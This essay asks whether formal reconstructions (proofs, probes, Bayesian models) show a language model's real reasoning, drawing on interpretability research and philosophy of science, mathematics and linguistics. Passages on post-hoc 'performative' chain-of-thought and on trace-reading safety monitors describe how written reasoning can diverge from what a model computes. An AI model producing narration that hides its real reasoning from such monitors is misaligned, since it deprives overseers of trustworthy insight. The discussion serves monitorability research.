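# Whether a formal reconstruction of a language model's reasoning shows the model's own structure

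## The question and the terms it needs

A formal reconstruction of a language model's reasoning is a proof, graph, probabilistic model or algorithm that an analyst offers as the structure of that reasoning. Researchers fit these structures to the text a model writes and to the numbers it computes while writing it. A structure can fit because the model works that way, because the task is so simple that many procedures would produce the same text or numbers, or because the structure is flexible enough to fit nearly anything. The analyst needs evidence beyond the fit to tell these cases apart.

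A language model is a neural network, a very large arithmetical formula whose constants are set by training on text rather than by a programmer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training are inscrutable even to its developers. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces one new token at a time. Each new token is added to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

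Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass tokens through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer's two working parts. One processes information at each token's position, and the other, called attention, moves information between positions. A hidden state is the list of numbers the network computes at a given layer and position, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance.

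The text that a model writes between a question and its final answer is called its chain of thought, or trace. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) writes the context as C, the trace as R = (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ), where each Rᵢ is one sentence, and the answer as A. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, traces began in 2022 as a prompting trick. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write traces without being prompted to.

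The network reads its trace back in, so the trace is more than a report. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a form of working memory. Within a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. A short series can be completed without the text, so on an easy problem the written steps may or may not contribute to the answer.

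### One proof and three mechanisms

Suppose a language model is given this problem: "Every A is a B. Every B is a C. Rex is an A. Is Rex a C?" The model writes "Rex is an A and every A is a B, so Rex is a B. Every B is a C, so Rex is a C", and then answers "yes".

An analyst can turn this into a proof. The premises are ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), ∀x (B(x) → C(x)) and A(rex), where ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". The first step derives B(rex) and the second derives C(rex). Both use modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude "this is a G" from "every F is a G" and "this is an F". Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a set of questions for this kind of analysis. The sentences are simple enough that a program can translate each line of a trace back into logic and check whether it follows from the lines before. In one of their examples, Fae is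 a cat, cats are carnivores, and so Fae is a carnivore.

The proof fits the Rex text perfectly. At least three mechanisms could have produced that text.

In *stepwise derivation*, the model's hidden states combine "Rex is an A" with "every A is a B" to produce B, and the model then writes "Rex is a B". It takes that sentence as input and combines it with "every B is a C" to produce C. The final "yes" depends on this result, so a different middle step would have led to a different answer.

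*Early answer.* By the time the network has processed the question, its hidden states already fix the answer as "yes". It then writes steps that fit the question and the answer, but it would have answered "yes" after almost any steps. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) study this possibility, known as post-hoc reasoning, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) distinguishes "load-bearing reasoning" from "plausible post-commitment narration".

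How the network arrived at its early "yes" is a separate question. The answer may have been a guess, or the network may have run both deductions in its hidden states before writing a word. In the second case, the proof would describe a real computation in the model, although that computation did not happen in the written steps.

In *pattern completion*, the model continues a familiar sequence and copies the letters into their usual slots. Textbooks, puzzles and web pages contain many arguments of this shape, and most of them end in "yes". No hidden state represents the fact that Rex is a B. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) argues that logic problems are inherently open to this, because simple statistics of a problem can indicate its answer even in a well-built dataset. For instance, a problem with more rules has more routes to any given conclusion. The computer scientist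 Subbarao Kambhampati has a related view of reasoning models in general, telling Quanta Magazine that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

The line between pattern completion and derivation is not perfectly sharp. A slot-filling routine that worked for any letters and any number of steps, and stopped whenever the premises failed to connect, would be hard to distinguish from deduction, and perhaps there is no need to distinguish them. This report uses "pattern completion" more narrowly, to mean a routine that depends on familiar wording and goes wrong when the wording is unfamiliar.

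The conclusion also has more than one proof. A reasoner could join the two rules into "every A is a C" and apply that to Rex in a single step, without concluding that Rex is a B. The analyst picks the proof that includes that conclusion because the trace mentions B, but the network may have used the other proof.

### Three claims about the same structure

Someone who says that the model "carried out the two-step proof" could mean any of three things.

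The descriptive claim is that the formal structure matches what the model writes or answers. For Rex, the claim is true if the sentences parse into a valid proof. It is compatible with any process inside the network, including all three mechanisms.

The decodability claim is that the parts of the structure can be read off the model's hidden states. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a chosen variable from those states. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) writes the probe as a function g that takes f_l(x), the hidden state at layer l for input x, and predicts a property z. Here z would be whether "Rex is a B" is true, false or undetermined. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses probes this way, one proposition at a time, on short texts that describe, for example, whether a chest is empty or has a key in it. The decodability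 claim is stronger than the descriptive claim because it is about the model's internals. It would be false of a network that wrote the right sentences while its hidden states carried no information about the middle step.

The causal claim is that the model produces its answer through states that play the roles the formal structure assigns them. For example, some state represents "Rex is a B", the premises cause that state, and the conclusion depends on it. This claim is stronger still, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes two criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that make the same distinction. A pattern of activity must carry information about something, and the system must use that information for the task.

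Another problem with the Rex example is that the premises already settle whether he is a B. Even if the model's hidden states only store the premises, a powerful enough probe could deduce the answer from them. The analyst would then have found the middle step in the probe's computation rather than the model's. The standard precaution is a control comparison, which means running the same analysis where the structure is known to be absent, such as on an untrained network or with shuffled labels.

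*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to give the general reason why evidence for one claim does not establish a stronger one. The lowest rung is association (whether two things occur together), the middle rung is intervention (whether changing one changes the other), and the top rung is counterfactuals (whether changing one would have changed the other on a particular occasion). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above.

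Their worked example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a hidden state predicts refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the hidden state and the refusal. If overwriting the hidden state changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown that the state has an effect under the conditions tested, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism. More observational data would not generally close the gap between the lower rungs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what would happen under intervention.

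Of the three claims about Rex, the descriptive and decodability claims both belong on Pearl's first rung, observation, and differ only in where the analyst looks. The causal claim belongs on the second rung, intervention. The further claim that the model answered "yes" *this time* because of its "Rex is a B" state is a counterfactual, which belongs on the third rung. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

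### Telling the mechanisms apart

More than one explanation fits the Rex text, so the mechanism lacks identifiability, the property that only one explanation passes the test being used. Philosophers met the same difficulty long before language models, when they asked which rule a person or a calculating machine is really following. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

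For Rex the equivalent of the magnet is a change to the problem or to the network. It helps to add an idle premise, "no D is a C", which plays no part in the original proof. The mechanisms then predict different things:

| What the researcher does | Stepwise derivation | Early answer | Pattern completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses a premise to "every C is a B", so that nothing follows about Rex and C | The model does not conclude that Rex is a C | Depends on how the network reaches its early answer | The familiar steps, then "yes" |
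| Tries to read the final answer from hidden states before the trace begins | Not yet readable | Readable | Perhaps readable, since the pattern includes its ending |
| Changes the written "Rex is a B" to "Rex is a D" and lets the model continue | "No" | "Yes" | Probably "yes", if the usual ending wins out |
| Replaces the hidden state for "Rex is a B" with one for "Rex is a D" while the model writes its trace | "No" | "Yes" | No such state to replace, so no systematic effect |

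None of these tests is conclusive by itself. When a probe reads the answer early, a powerful enough probe may have computed the answer itself. A model that derives its steps might still answer "yes" after a step is changed to "Rex is a D", because it might correct a step that does not follow from the premises. Replacing a hidden state can fail because the words "Rex is a B" are still in the text, and the network can read them again.

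If the network ran both deductions while it processed the question, a replacement made during the trace comes too late to change the answer. The same replacement made before the answer was fixed should change "yes" to "no". The last test can therefore distinguish an early guess from an early deduction, provided the researcher knows where and when to intervene.

Lindsey and colleagues frame a factual question in the same way. A model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may first represent "Texas" internally, or it may have memorised the whole sentence. If it uses the "Texas" step, replacing that representation with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento". Because this prediction names a particular wrong answer in advance, confirming it is much stronger evidence than finding that the model gets worse when someone interferes with it.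 A network may also run a deduction and a shortcut side by side, in which case the question is how much each contributes to the answer.

### Why the difference matters in practice

Developers already use traces as a safety check. Korbak and colleagues describe automated monitors that read a model's trace and flag signs of harmful intent, so that the developer can block, replace or review the response. They recommend the practice but warn that traces are incomplete records of what the model computes. Researchers use traces too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveys explicitly treat the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model, and that papers in high-stakes domains rely on it especially heavily.

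*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers score traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The Rex trace should receive the highest scores on both, whichever of the three mechanisms produced it, because both scores measure properties of the text. Emmons and colleagues offer them as a complement to adversarial stress tests, which is the right way to use them.

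Some people doubt that the causal claim is worth investigating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that most safety analyses may not need a trace to record every step, and that a trace is better understood as a scratchpad than as a narrative. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof, because a reader can check it line by line and its validity doesn't depend on what produced it.

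That reply is much weaker when nobody can check the output independently, or when the auditor wants to know what the model will do on an untried prompt. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in the same article, wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust these systems. In the Rex example, a model that derives its answer step by step should still answer correctly when a premise is reversed, while one that completes a pattern should fail. An auditor who reads only the trace for the original question would pass both.

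Explanations of a model's internals carry the same risk, and their wording often hides it. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", such as when a programmer names a loop UNDERSTAND and then believes that it understands. He advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced. Labeling a hidden state "Rex is a B" can lead to the same mistake. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, but a reader who takes "encodes" to mean "uses" will still infer a causal claim.

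## Philosophical arguments about formalising an informal practice

Philosophers have long argued about formal reconstructions of how people reason. Philosophers of science disagree about whether researchers weigh evidence by the rules of probability, and philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether the proofs in journals are fundamentally logical derivations. These reconstructions are easier to check than in the case of Rex, because scientists and mathematicians often leave notebooks, drafts and testimony in addition to their finished work.

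### Painting by number

A Bayesian account of science represents a researcher's confidence in a hypothesis H as a number between 0 and 1. The number before the evidence E arrives is the prior, P(H), and the number afterwards is the posterior, P(H | E). Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Scientists rarely write down the probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires. Many instead use significance tests, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the effect were absent. Some Bayesians reply that these scientists are applying Bayes' theorem without realising it, and construct priors that lead to the same conclusion.

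The philosopher Deborah Mayo replies with an imaginary conversation in *The New Experimentalism and the Bayesian Way*, a chapter of *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A paint-by-number artist tells Leonardo da Vinci that he can devise a kit that yields the Mona Lisa, so Leonardo is a painter by number whether he knows it or not. Leonardo answers that the artist could devise the kit only by starting from the finished painting. He adds that he used no kit himself and would never have arrived at the picture if he had needed one first.

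Applied to science, the argument runs as follows:

1. Once a scientist has reached a conclusion, an analyst with enough freedom can find priors from which Bayes' theorem gives the same conclusion.
2. The analyst finds those priors by working backwards from the conclusion.
3. The scientist reached the conclusion by other means, such as a significance test.
4. The analyst's success is therefore no reason to think that a scientist with only Bayesian tools would have got there.
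5. So the reconstruction does not show that the scientist was a Bayesian, and it earns Bayesian methods no credit for the result.

Mayo grants the opening premise for the sake of argument, though she thinks it stretches the truth in many cases. Arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior odds of H as the prior odds multiplied by k, where k is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. Suppose k is 10 and a scientist ends up 95% confident in H, which is odds of 19 to 1. Prior odds of 1.9 to 1, or about 66%, reproduce her conclusion. If she had ended up at 50%, a prior of about 9% would have reproduced it. An analyst who chooses the prior last can therefore reproduce any conclusion short of certainty.

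Mayo relies on the historical record for the claim that scientists use other means. One of her cases comes from the historian Peter Galison's work on the search for neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino strikes matter without producing a particle called a muon. A group of physicists known as HWPF recorded 56 events with a muon and 54 without. Some of the 54 might have been ordinary events whose muon flew off at a wide angle and missed the detector. The group used a computer simulation to calculate that this would account for 24 events. The gap between 54/56 and 24/56 was 5.1 standard deviations, far too large to attribute to chance, so escaping muons could not explain the result. The physicists did not start with a degree of belief in neutral currents and update it.

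A Bayesian summary would also have left out information the scientists used. Mayo points out that two laboratories could report the same low posterior when one found a discrepancy of two standard deviations and the other found one of ten. A third laboratory that saw only the posterior would not know whether it came from a striking result or a sceptical prior. A reconstruction can therefore match a scientist's conclusion but omit the information that guided her next experiment.

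This argument depends more than it may seem to on the premise about what the scientist actually did. The kit's late date shows only that the kit is no evidence about Leonardo's method. To conclude that he did *not* paint by number, we also need his word or some other record. Even a record of a scientist's reasoning may not settle whether it was Bayesian, because a Bayesian can say that the updating was tacit. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour observes that Bayesians are "singularly unembarrassed" by how rarely scientists argue in explicit probabilities, because they think reasoning can be probabilistic without appearing so.

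### Glymour's complaint

Glymour wants a theory of confirmation to explain why good scientific arguments are good. He concedes that an analyst can make almost any particular inference agree with Bayes' theorem by assigning degrees of belief more or less ad hoc, but holds that "we learn nothing from this agreement". Unlike Mayo, who asks which method deserves the credit, he is concerned with what the reconstruction has explained.

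He answers that it explains very little, even if the assigned degrees of belief happen to be the scientist's own. They would then be autobiography, which might explain why she moved from her premises to her conclusion, but not why her argument should influence anyone else. This objection matters less when the question is how a particular reasoner works, because accurate autobiography would answer that question, but the charge of arbitrariness still applies in full.

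Glymour also raised the problem of old evidence, which Garber considers especially serious. Scientists often argue from facts they knew long before the theory, as Copernicus did from centuries of observations. Under Bayes' theorem, a fact that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything. This objection, that the Bayesian scheme fits too little of scientific practice, is the opposite of the complaint that ad hoc degrees of belief let it fit too much.

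Another of Glymour's examples takes a good theory and replaces every occurrence of a quantity that does not appear in the statement of the evidence with a combination of new quantities, say *m* with *a* + *b*. The altered theory entails the same evidence as the original. By Bayesian principles, evidence that confirms either theory confirms the other, but in practice that evidence does not seem to support splitting *m* into *a* and *b*. Similarly, if nothing in the data bears on an intermediate step of a formal reconstruction, the reconstruction's good fit does not support that step.

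### Fitting one case and fitting every case

Mayo returned to her analogy in a 2012 blog post, *Painting-by-Number #1*, and readers objected in the comments. One of them, Corey, accepted that a Bayesian cannot claim another method's success by redescribing it, but he objected to a mocking name for reconstruction itself, because translating a method into Bayesian terms may help a Bayesian understand it. Mayo agreed that reconstruction can serve that purpose. This does not weaken her argument, because someone can translate a method to understand it without claiming that its users were thinking in the translated terms.

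An anonymous commenter made the more damaging point that the reconstructions he had in mind covered all possible data sets, apart from approximations for large samples, rather than a single application. Mayo replied that she did not see how this bore on the issue. It is relevant because a reconstruction that covers all possible data sets does not work backwards from a finished conclusion.

In a textbook example, a researcher takes *n* measurements with a known spread σ to find out whether the true mean is above zero. A significance test gives the probability of a sample average at least as large as the observed average x̄ if the true mean were zero. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, which favours no value of the mean, calculates the probability that the true mean is zero or less. Both probabilities equal Φ(−√n · x̄/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left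 of z. They agree for every possible x̄, and the Bayesian fixed the prior before seeing the data.

Glymour describes Roger Rosencrantz's way of measuring the difference, which compares the number of possible outcomes that a hypothesis would fit well enough with the number that it would not. Rosencrantz calls this ratio the hypothesis's observed sample coverage, and the smaller it is, the more severely an observation tests the hypothesis. Every conclusion fits if the analyst picks the prior last, but most do not once the prior is fixed. Suppose the scientist who started at 66% had instead seen evidence ten times more probable if H is false. She should then have dropped to about 16%, so if she had reported 60%, the reconstruction would have been wrong about her.

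This is a large improvement, but it does not remove the problem of surplus parts. Glymour notes that adding an irrelevant hypothesis to a theory does not change what the theory covers. Even a perfect match on every data set does not show which procedure produced the answers. In the textbook example, the tester calculates the tail of a distribution and the Bayesian multiplies a prior by a likelihood, but someone who sees only their answers cannot tell which method each used. Psychologists who fit Bayesian models to human judgement face the same difficulty.

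Records of how people worked can sometimes help. Jean, another commenter on Mayo's post, discussed *Gravity's Shadow*, in which the sociologist Harry Collins gives mainly social causes for physicists' rejection of Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. According to Jean, Collins's own footnotes contain plenty of other reasons. Weber had made statistical errors, and some detections that supposedly coincided at two laboratories were an hour apart, because the laboratories were in different time zones. Jean concluded that a social account can fit the episode even if social factors did not decide it.

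### Informal proofs and formal derivations

Mathematical proofs should be the easiest kind of reasoning to reconstruct formally, since they are already so close to logic. Mathematicians write informal proofs, in prose mixed with symbols, for other mathematicians to read. A formal derivation is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Hardly anyone writes out the derivation that corresponds to an ordinary proof.

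In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed that informal proofs *indicate* derivations. On this view, a correct proof points to some derivation that a machine could check, but the proof is not itself a shorthand version of a derivation. Azzouni wanted to explain why, as *Rigour and Proof* (Tatton-Brown, 2020) describes it, a mathematician who thinks a proof is valid can generally convince others or else comes to see a flaw in it.

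Carl and Koepke, in *Interpreting Naproche*, offer their computer program Naproche as support for Azzouni. It automatically turns simple proofs written in natural language into derivations, which shows that such texts contain enough information for the program to find a derivation. But Naproche uses automatic theorem proving, so the program may have supplied some of the steps itself, much as a powerful probe can derive "Rex is a B" on its own. The same worry applies to programs that translate a model's trace into logic.

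The mathematician Yehuda Rav defended informal proof against Azzouni. He argued that much mathematical reasoning depends on what the symbols mean and uses moves specific to its subject, and that formal calculi cannot capture these. He also thought that proofs do more than certify theorems. Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, describes Rav's thought experiment about a computer that answers any mathematical question with certainty but gives no proofs. Rav called it "a death blow to mathematics", because mathematicians would stop having ideas.

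Aberdein sorts the steps of mathematical arguments by their relation to derivations. Some steps match a rule of logic directly. Others stand for a whole block of a derivation, the way a macro in a computer program stands for a block of code. In a third, looser kind of step, the link between data and conclusion need not be deductive. A looser step may correspond to a derivation, but no procedure will always find that derivation. Anyone who says that proofs simply are derivations has to deny that they contain looser steps, and Aberdein argues against that denial.

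He also cites fieldwork by Michael Barany and Donald MacKenzie, who found that most of the formalism of official mathematics appears only when researchers write up a result they already believe. Like the paint-by-number kit, the formal version comes after the original, but unlike the kit, it can reveal that something is wrong with the original. Every researcher they interviewed described conclusions that turned out not to hold during formalisation, or errors found after the paper was drafted, submitted or even accepted.

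Tanswell (2015), in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, raises a different objection to Azzouni, that each informal proof has too many different formal proofs associated with it. A well-known puzzle provides an example. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. The informal proof is short. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so after 30 dominoes the two squares left over have the same colour. They are therefore not adjacent, and the last domino cannot cover them.

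Suppose the missing corners are white. One formaliser might prove that a complete covering would pair each black square with exactly one white square, which is impossible with 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Another might assign +1 to each black square and −1 to each white one. The two squares under any domino then add up to 0, so a covered board would total 0, but this board totals 2. A third might follow the prose more closely and prove by induction that, however many dominoes are down, the uncovered squares include two more black than white. These derivations share an idea but differ in their concepts and steps, and the paragraph of prose does not determine which of them is the right formalisation.

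Azzouni has a partial defence, since he said only that a proof indicates "one or another" derivation. If the claim is that a correct proof requires *some* derivation to exist, there can be many. But if the derivation is supposed to be what mathematicians grasp, or the reason they agree, it matters which one it is. The two proofs that Rex is a C raise the same question of which derivation is meant, on a smaller scale.

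Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, finds a regress in the related view that a proof is a recipe for a derivation. On this view, a proof has to persuade the reader that a suitable derivation exists. But that is itself a mathematical conclusion, so we still need an account of how the proof establishes it. Azzouni later gave up the original form of his view because he found no plausible way for mathematicians to be responding to derivations that in most cases do not exist. Tatton-Brown, who thinks Tanswell's criticisms appear valid, offers a different explanation of why mathematicians agree, intended to be simpler than Azzouni's.

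### What makes a formalisation adequate

If an argument has many formalisations, we need a way to choose among them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, adopt two criteria from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. Let S be a sentence and the formula φ a proposed formalisation of it.

- *Reliability*: whenever an argument form with φ as a premise or conclusion is valid, the clear natural-language arguments of that form, with S in the place of φ, are intuitively correct.
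- *Ambitiousness*: φ is a better formalisation the more of the intuitively correct arguments containing S it makes valid.

A reliable formula, in other words, does not approve bad arguments, and an ambitious one approves as many good arguments as it can.

Consider an argument that someone might make after a party: "Everyone who fell ill had eaten a dish from the buffet. Anna and Ben fell ill. So there is a dish that Anna and Ben both ate." Write I(x) for "x fell ill", D(y) for "y is a dish from the buffet" and E(x, y) for "x ate y". The symbol ∃y means "there is at least one y such that", and ∧ means "and". The opening sentence has two natural formalisations:

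φ₁ = ∀x (I(x) → ∃y (D(y) ∧ E(x, y)))

φ₂ = ∃y (D(y) ∧ ∀x (I(x) → E(x, y)))

φ₁ means that each person who fell ill ate some dish, possibly a different one, while φ₂ means that they all ate the same dish. The argument about Anna and Ben is valid with φ₂ but not with φ₁.

If the speaker meant only that each of them ate something from the buffet, the argument is bad, and φ₂ is unreliable because it makes the argument valid. φ₂ is also less ambitious than φ₁. Suppose that only Anna and Ben fell ill, that Anna ate only the soup and Ben only the prawns, and that both dishes came from the buffet. It follows that everyone who fell ill had eaten a dish from the buffet. φ₁ makes this inference valid, but φ₂ does not.

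If the speaker would have gone on to say "It was the prawns", the argument about Anna and Ben is correct, but φ₁ does not validate it. φ₁ also validates the inference from the soup and the prawns, which is now incorrect. Each formula fails both criteria when the speaker meant the other one. We can use the criteria to choose a formula only after deciding which arguments are correct, which here requires knowing what the speaker meant.

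Fuenmayor and Benzmüller settle such questions with the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. They assume that the conclusion follows from the premises and set aside formalisations on which it does not. Under this principle, one would therefore choose φ₂. If the speaker had made the easy mistake of inferring "the same dish" from "some dish or other", φ₂ would hide it.

Their method also allows a great deal of freedom. It searches many candidate formalisations, leaves the choice of logic open, and has the interpreter supply missing axioms that would make the argument valid. This is sensible when the aim is to find the best version of an argument in metaphysics, which is the kind of material they work on. But it is a poor way to find out how someone reasoned, because such a wide search will often succeed however the person reasoned.

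Even when the meaning is clear, the two criteria do not identify a reasoning procedure. "No one fell ill without having eaten a dish from the buffet" has a formula that looks different from φ₁ but is logically equivalent to it. Equivalent formulas make the same arguments valid, so reliability and ambitiousness cannot distinguish between them. Peregrin and Svoboda add criteria of simplicity and of similarity to the sentence's grammar. These would favour φ₁ here, but on the basis of the speaker's wording rather than evidence about the speaker's thinking.

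Peregrin and Svoboda describe formalisation as aiming at reflective equilibrium, a state in which general principles and particular judgements agree because each has been adjusted to the other. The philosopher Georg Brun uses the same idea as a method for revising concepts. If analysts may revise a judgement about an argument to fit a formula, as well as revise the formula to fit the judgement, formalisation does more than describe what people already do.

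### Formalisation as improvement

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought the purpose of formalising a concept was to change it. In what he called explication, we replace an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place. It should also be precise, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as those aims allow. Carnap's example was "fish", a word that once covered whales. Zoologists replaced the older concept with a narrower one about which they could say much more. As Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain, Carnap held that sentences fixing the meaning of a term rest on a decision about how to use it, not on observation.

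An explication would replace the buffet sentence with φ₁ or φ₂, and speakers would have to choose between them. Nobody would claim that speakers had been thinking in either formula all along. Glymour wanted more from a theory of confirmation than precise replacements for informal notions. He also wanted it to show, without arbitrary assumptions, that particular judgements in the history of science followed its principles.

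P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He argued that a scientific substitute doesn't help someone puzzled by an ordinary concept, just as a physiology textbook wouldn't help someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that for some of them it is better to make a special tool.

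Carnap and Strawson both have a point, because they are talking about different tasks. Mayo's argument does not apply to Carnap's position, since offering Leonardo a better way to paint does not imply that he used it. But an explication is then no longer evidence about the original practice. If the formal version may depart from the original wherever that is useful, a mismatch does not count against it, and a match reveals little about how anyone reasoned. Strawson's objection is strongest when someone builds an improved version and then presents it as an account of what people were doing before.

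### How much a fit shows about the procedure

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the reconstruction was to fit anyway. Suppose the reconstruction is certain to fit a person's work if they followed a certain procedure, and has probability q of fitting if they did not. By Bayes' theorem, a fit multiplies the odds that they followed the procedure by 1/q. A fit therefore cannot lower those odds, but it barely raises them if q is close to 1.

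An analyst who works backwards and can freely adjust the reconstruction has a q near 1. If q is 0.95, someone who thought the procedure 50% likely should move only to about 51% after seeing a fit. If the analyst fixed the reconstruction in advance and it had only a 1% chance of fitting by other means, that person should move to 99%. Mayo rejects the Bayesian account of science but reaches much the same conclusion. She holds that evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis has passed a test it would very probably have failed if it were false. For Rex, early answering and pattern completion produce the same text as stepwise derivation, so q is 1 and the proof's fit does not favour any of the three.

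A reconstruction made afterwards is not evidence that the procedure was absent. Tanswell's objection shows that the text of a proof does not single out one derivation, but a particular mathematician may still have worked through one, as people who write proofs for a computer to check routinely do. Similarly, if an unknown painter who left no testimony had made the Mona Lisa, a paint-by-numbers kit devised from the finished picture would not show whether the painter had used such a kit, but numbered outlines under the paint would be good evidence that the painter had.

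## Philosophical arguments about which formal description a system really follows

Scientists and mathematicians can at least describe how they worked, but most speakers of English cannot state the rules that make a sentence well formed, even though they recognise such a sentence at once. Linguists therefore have to work out the rules from what people say and accept. Different sets of rules can generate exactly the same sentences, and it is not obvious what would make one of them the set that speakers really use.

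### Fitting and guiding

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two grammars of English, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and the other a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning they count the same infinite set of sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

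Both grammars *fit* the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. But each grammar *guides* only half of them, because a grammar guides behaviour only if it helps cause it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it, just as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone without guiding it.

For Quine, a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers proposed a middle category, in which speakers follow one particular set of rules without being able to state them. The causal claim about a language model needs this category too, because a network could compute by a rule that is never stated in its output.

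Quine is open to the idea but asks what would count as evidence for it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is the real one won't help, because linguists themselves don't yet know what they mean by "real". Asking whether ABC is a good sentence won't help either, because both grammars allow it. The evidence has to come from some other disposition of speakers, and Quine suggests looking at which transformations or inferences they are willing to make.

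### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans found other evidence of this kind in how people learn and lose a language. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) examines at length his example of a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* for being bald, *Fa* means that John is bald.

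One theory of this language, T1, has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for *Fa* is that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

Another theory, T2, has 21 axioms. Ten give the bearers of the names, for example that *a* denotes John. Ten give the conditions for the predicates, for example that an object satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald. The last is a rule of composition, that a sentence is true if and only if the object its name denotes satisfies its predicate. T2 has no axiom about *Fa*, but three of its axioms together yield the result:

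1. *Fa* is true if and only if the object that *a* denotes satisfies *F* (composition).
2. So *Fa* is true if and only if John satisfies *F* (axiom for *a*).
3. So *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald (axiom for *F*).

Each of the 100 sentences has the same meaning under T1 as under T2. A speaker who understands every sentence therefore fits both, and further testing of this kind could not distinguish them, because there are no more sentences.

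Evans reads each theory as a claim about the causes of the speaker's understanding. If T1 describes her, she has 100 separate internal states, each of which causes her to understand one sentence. If T2 describes her, she has 20, one for each name and predicate. Two of these states explain her response to any one sentence, and each state helps explain her responses to ten sentences.

These claims lead to different predictions about learning. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences about John and the ten about baldness, which makes 19 sentences because *Fa* belongs to both groups. A T2 speaker has now met every name and every predicate, so she should understand the remaining 81 sentences without further teaching, whereas a T1 speaker would have to learn each of them individually.

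The predictions about loss differ in the same way. If an injury destroys a T2 speaker's state for *a*, she should lose all ten sentences about John at once and keep the other 90. A T1 speaker has no such state to lose, so there is no particular reason to expect her to lose sentences that share a name or predicate together. Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's brain would settle which theory she follows, but that these two kinds of evidence could favour T2 long before anyone had such an account.

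### Davies's causal version

Martin Davies generalized Evans's idea into the mirror constraint, which requires the structure of a theory's derivations to match the causal structure of the speaker's understanding. If the theory uses the same axiom to derive several results, a single causal state must contribute to the speaker's grasp of all of them.

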